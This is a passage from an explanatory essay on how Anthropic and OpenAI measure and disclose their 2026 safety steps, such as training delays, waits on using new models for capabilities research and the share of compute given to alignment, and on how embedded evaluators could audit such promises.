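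The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, postponing the run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms, so the run starts six weeks late but benefits from six more weeks of improvements. If Lifland is right, Anthropic may also have given up much less than six weeks of its lead.

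Anthropic's other experiment could do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days.

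| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also the AI Futures Project's estimates, and Lifland warns that they are highly uncertain. The longer wait assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement to a model. A 14-day wait can achieve more than a six-week delay because it applies to each new model, so it repeatedly slows the use of one model to help build the next.

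Lifland's numbers measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Amodei mainly wanted better security and alignment for one model, and six weeks may be enough to make a real difference to both. The two disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and regards a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far too short.

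The delay's cost to Anthropic is also hard to estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports Amodei's statement that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", and the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. But it had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though it suggests they weren't very worried about it.

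Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to compare. The public headcounts include some of their safety staff but don't cover compute, and outsiders can't tell from them whether the three companies shifted resources in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### The new steps beside the old pledge

OpenAI's 20% pledge failed partly because nobody outside the company, and few people inside it, could say what the pledge required in a given quarter. The 2026 steps are more concrete. For example, anyone with access to the company's records could find out whether a particular training run started in November. But most of the steps temporarily restrict capabilities work, whereas the pledge promised resources to alignment.

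| Step | What the company counts | Share of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Compute for superintelligence alignment | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI's pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Not a share | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not a share | Until OpenAI has enough evidence of alignment |
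| Anthropic's delay | The start of pretraining for one model | Not a share | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's staff moves | Technical employees moved to safety work | No total given | No end date given |
| Anthropic's wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | All such use | 14 days for each model |

Of these figures, only the pledge committed OpenAI to a percentage of a defined total, though OpenAI never published that total. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring overhead also has a clear base, but it isn't a commitment to any level of resources.

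In 2023 OpenAI did not name anyone to measure the compute it had promised. In 2026 both companies measured their own steps and chose what to publish. OpenAI published more than it had to, including data that made its own restriction look less effective.

Each company can also waive its own measures. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start training, and OpenAI decides when it has enough evidence to resume its big run. Competition could affect those decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. The 2023 announcement contained no such exception, but OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests because nobody had the job of stopping them.

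Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than pause for a fixed time. That is sensible, since two weeks might be far too short or longer than necessary. But such a commitment is harder to check than a two-week pause, because deciding whether a model is well enough aligned requires access to it and considerable judgement.

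### What an outsider can confirm

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could tell whether Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend several weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that Amodei had been so public about the delay that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake one.

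Tech Trenches, though generally scathing about the announcement, offers better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed in October that the company had delayed pretraining a new base model by "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. Outsiders can't learn from the prospectus whether the original November date was realistic, or how Anthropic used the chips instead.

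Amodei prefers checks by embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. He wrote in September that they could confirm "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. This matters, he admitted, because even in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

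Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to something similar. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies aren't giving evaluators full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders may therefore have to trust an evaluator's summary of evidence they can't see themselves.

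Mowshowitz doubts that any requirements for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and kept a separate one as its real policy.

### Should companies have to disclose the split?

AI companies now mostly support disclosing how dangerous their systems are and how fast they are advancing, rather than how much compute and staff they devote to safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and limits on how fast the frontier moves. Safety's share of compute or staff isn't one of them. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Pachocki also wants auditors, government agencies or international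 bodies to enforce common safety standards.

Dean and Larsen's proposal comes closest to what outsiders need to check the split, because it would have companies publish how they use their compute. The rules that Amodei and OpenAI favour would still help, because an evaluator who can inspect training runs could probably also see which teams use the chips, and a regulator could ask for that information later.

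Companies have two main objections to disclosing more. They want to keep commercial secrets, and much of their work is hard to classify.

The secrecy objection has some merit. OpenAI says it will balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information. A few percentages can easily reveal more than a company states. The Astra data, for example, reveal that about a quarter of the analysed compute was going to Astra-class models, which a rival might find useful. A rival would learn far less from one annual figure for safety's share of all research compute, and Anthropic has already published a weekly figure of that kind.

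Classification is a more serious problem because it affects even an honest company. Anthropic's rule for work that helps both safety and capabilities is already less strict than Dean and Larsen's. A company could also count monitoring as safety work. If it spent 6 units on other safety work and 94 on capabilities, adding 10 units of monitoring would raise its safety share from 6% to 14.5% without one extra alignment experiment. The 14-day wait depends on the same distinction, because Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself what qualifies. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei says in his essay that an evaluator could judge what qualifies, but doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days.

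A company could resolve much of this by publishing two percentages. The lower would count only alignment research that doesn't also improve capabilities, and the higher would add monitoring, security and research that does both. If the two were 3% and 15%, readers would at least know how much of the dispute was about definitions.

### A promise that someone could check

Suppose a company promised to spend at least 10% of its research compute on alignment research every quarter. It would use the stricter definition, so RLHF for its next product wouldn't count. If it had 500,000 H100-equivalents for research and ran them through a 13-week quarter, the total would be

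500,000 × 13 × 7 × 24 ≈ 1.09 billion chip-hours

and alignment would be due 109 million of them.

If the share were measured every quarter, managers couldn't put off most of the compute to a later year, as they could under the 2023 pledge. If it were measured against current compute, the amount would also grow with the company. That would make the promise much more expensive than a fixed amount, which is a good reason to choose a percentage the company can afford.

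An embedded evaluator could check the claim without reading every experiment. The company's records should show which jobs used which chips, so the evaluator could randomly sample 300 of the chip-hours labelled as alignment and look at the job behind each one. If all 300 were genuine, the evaluator could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the labelled compute was mislabelled, by the same 3 ÷ n rule that applies to safety tests. If 30 were product work, about a tenth of the claimed hours wouldn't count. A company that had claimed exactly 109 million chip-hours would then have supplied about 98 million and missed its target.

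The evaluator could publish the percentage and keep the number of chips private, which would answer most of the secrecy objection. The company could still waive the promise in an emergency, such as a break-in that forced it to shut down its clusters, but it would have to announce the waiver, give the reason and say when it would make up the missing hours. Under such a rule, OpenAI's managers could still have refused the Superalignment team's requests in 2024, but they couldn't have kept doing so for months without disclosing it.

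A sample of this kind shows whether chips went to alignment research, but not whether the research was good. A company could meet its target by running small experiments on far more chips than they need. To catch this, evaluators would have to understand the experiments well enough to judge how much compute each one needed, which would require much of the access that companies are reluctant to give.
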